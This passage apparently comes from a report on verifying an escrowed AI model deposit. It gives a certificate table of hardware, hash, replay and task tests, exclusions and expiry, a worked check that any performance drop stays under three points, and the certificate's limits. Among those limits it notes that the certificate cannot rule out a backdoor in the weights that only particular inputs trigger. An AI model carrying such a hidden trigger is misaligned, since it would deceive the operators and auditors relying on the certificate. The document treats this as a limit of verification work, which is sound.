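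| Hardware | Eight NVIDIA B300 chips, with the drivers and firmware in the manifest. No network |
| Integrity | All hashes match. Two parties rebuilt the engine from source and got the deposited image |
| Deployment | The developer's signed statement. No chip reports from the live service |
| Input test | Token numbers identical in 5,000 of 5,000 conversations |
| Replay test | 98.9 per cent of a million tokens match. Two of the developer's own servers match on 99.0 per cent |
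| Task test | 1,600 tasks on both systems. The rebuild solved 8 fewer, which makes a true drop of more than 3 points unlikely |
| Time | 17 hours to the first correct answer |
| Help requested | Eleven questions. The runbook answered nine and the team solved two. None went to the developer |
| Exclusions | Images, documents over 128,000 tokens, web search, safety classifiers, more than 50 users at once, other chips |
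| Expiry | 26 August 2027, or on any change to the model, engine, drivers or chips |
| Signatures | Developer: deployment. Escrow agent: integrity. Joint team: all tests, time and help requested |

A reader can check the task result by hand. Suppose the two systems got different results on 320 of the 1,600 tasks, with the rebuild ahead on 156 and the live service on 164. The rebuild is then 8 tasks behind, and chance alone would typically move that difference by about √320, or 18 tasks. Allowing for twice that much variation puts the drop at no more than 44 tasks, or 2.8 per cent of 1,600, so the team can rule out a drop of more than three points with reasonable confidence.

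A reader in a hurry should check the help received from the developer and the exclusions before the scores, because a single question to the developer fails a deposit. The operator should not plan to move excluded work across, and here that includes anything that starts from a photograph of a substation.

The certificate does not establish whether the weights contain a backdoor that only particular inputs trigger, whether the agent has kept the files secure since sealing them, or how far the model has fallen behind newer ones.

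The certificate's six-month term is a judgement about how quickly the files' surroundings change. The operator may replace a failed chip with a newer model or install a security update to the driver, and the live service will have diverged from the reference system, even though the files don't decay. After such a change, the old certificate describes a machine that the operator no longer has. If nothing has changed by August, the agent can recheck the hashes, the team can repeat the input test on the operator's machines, and the parties can renew the certificate without another full rebuild.
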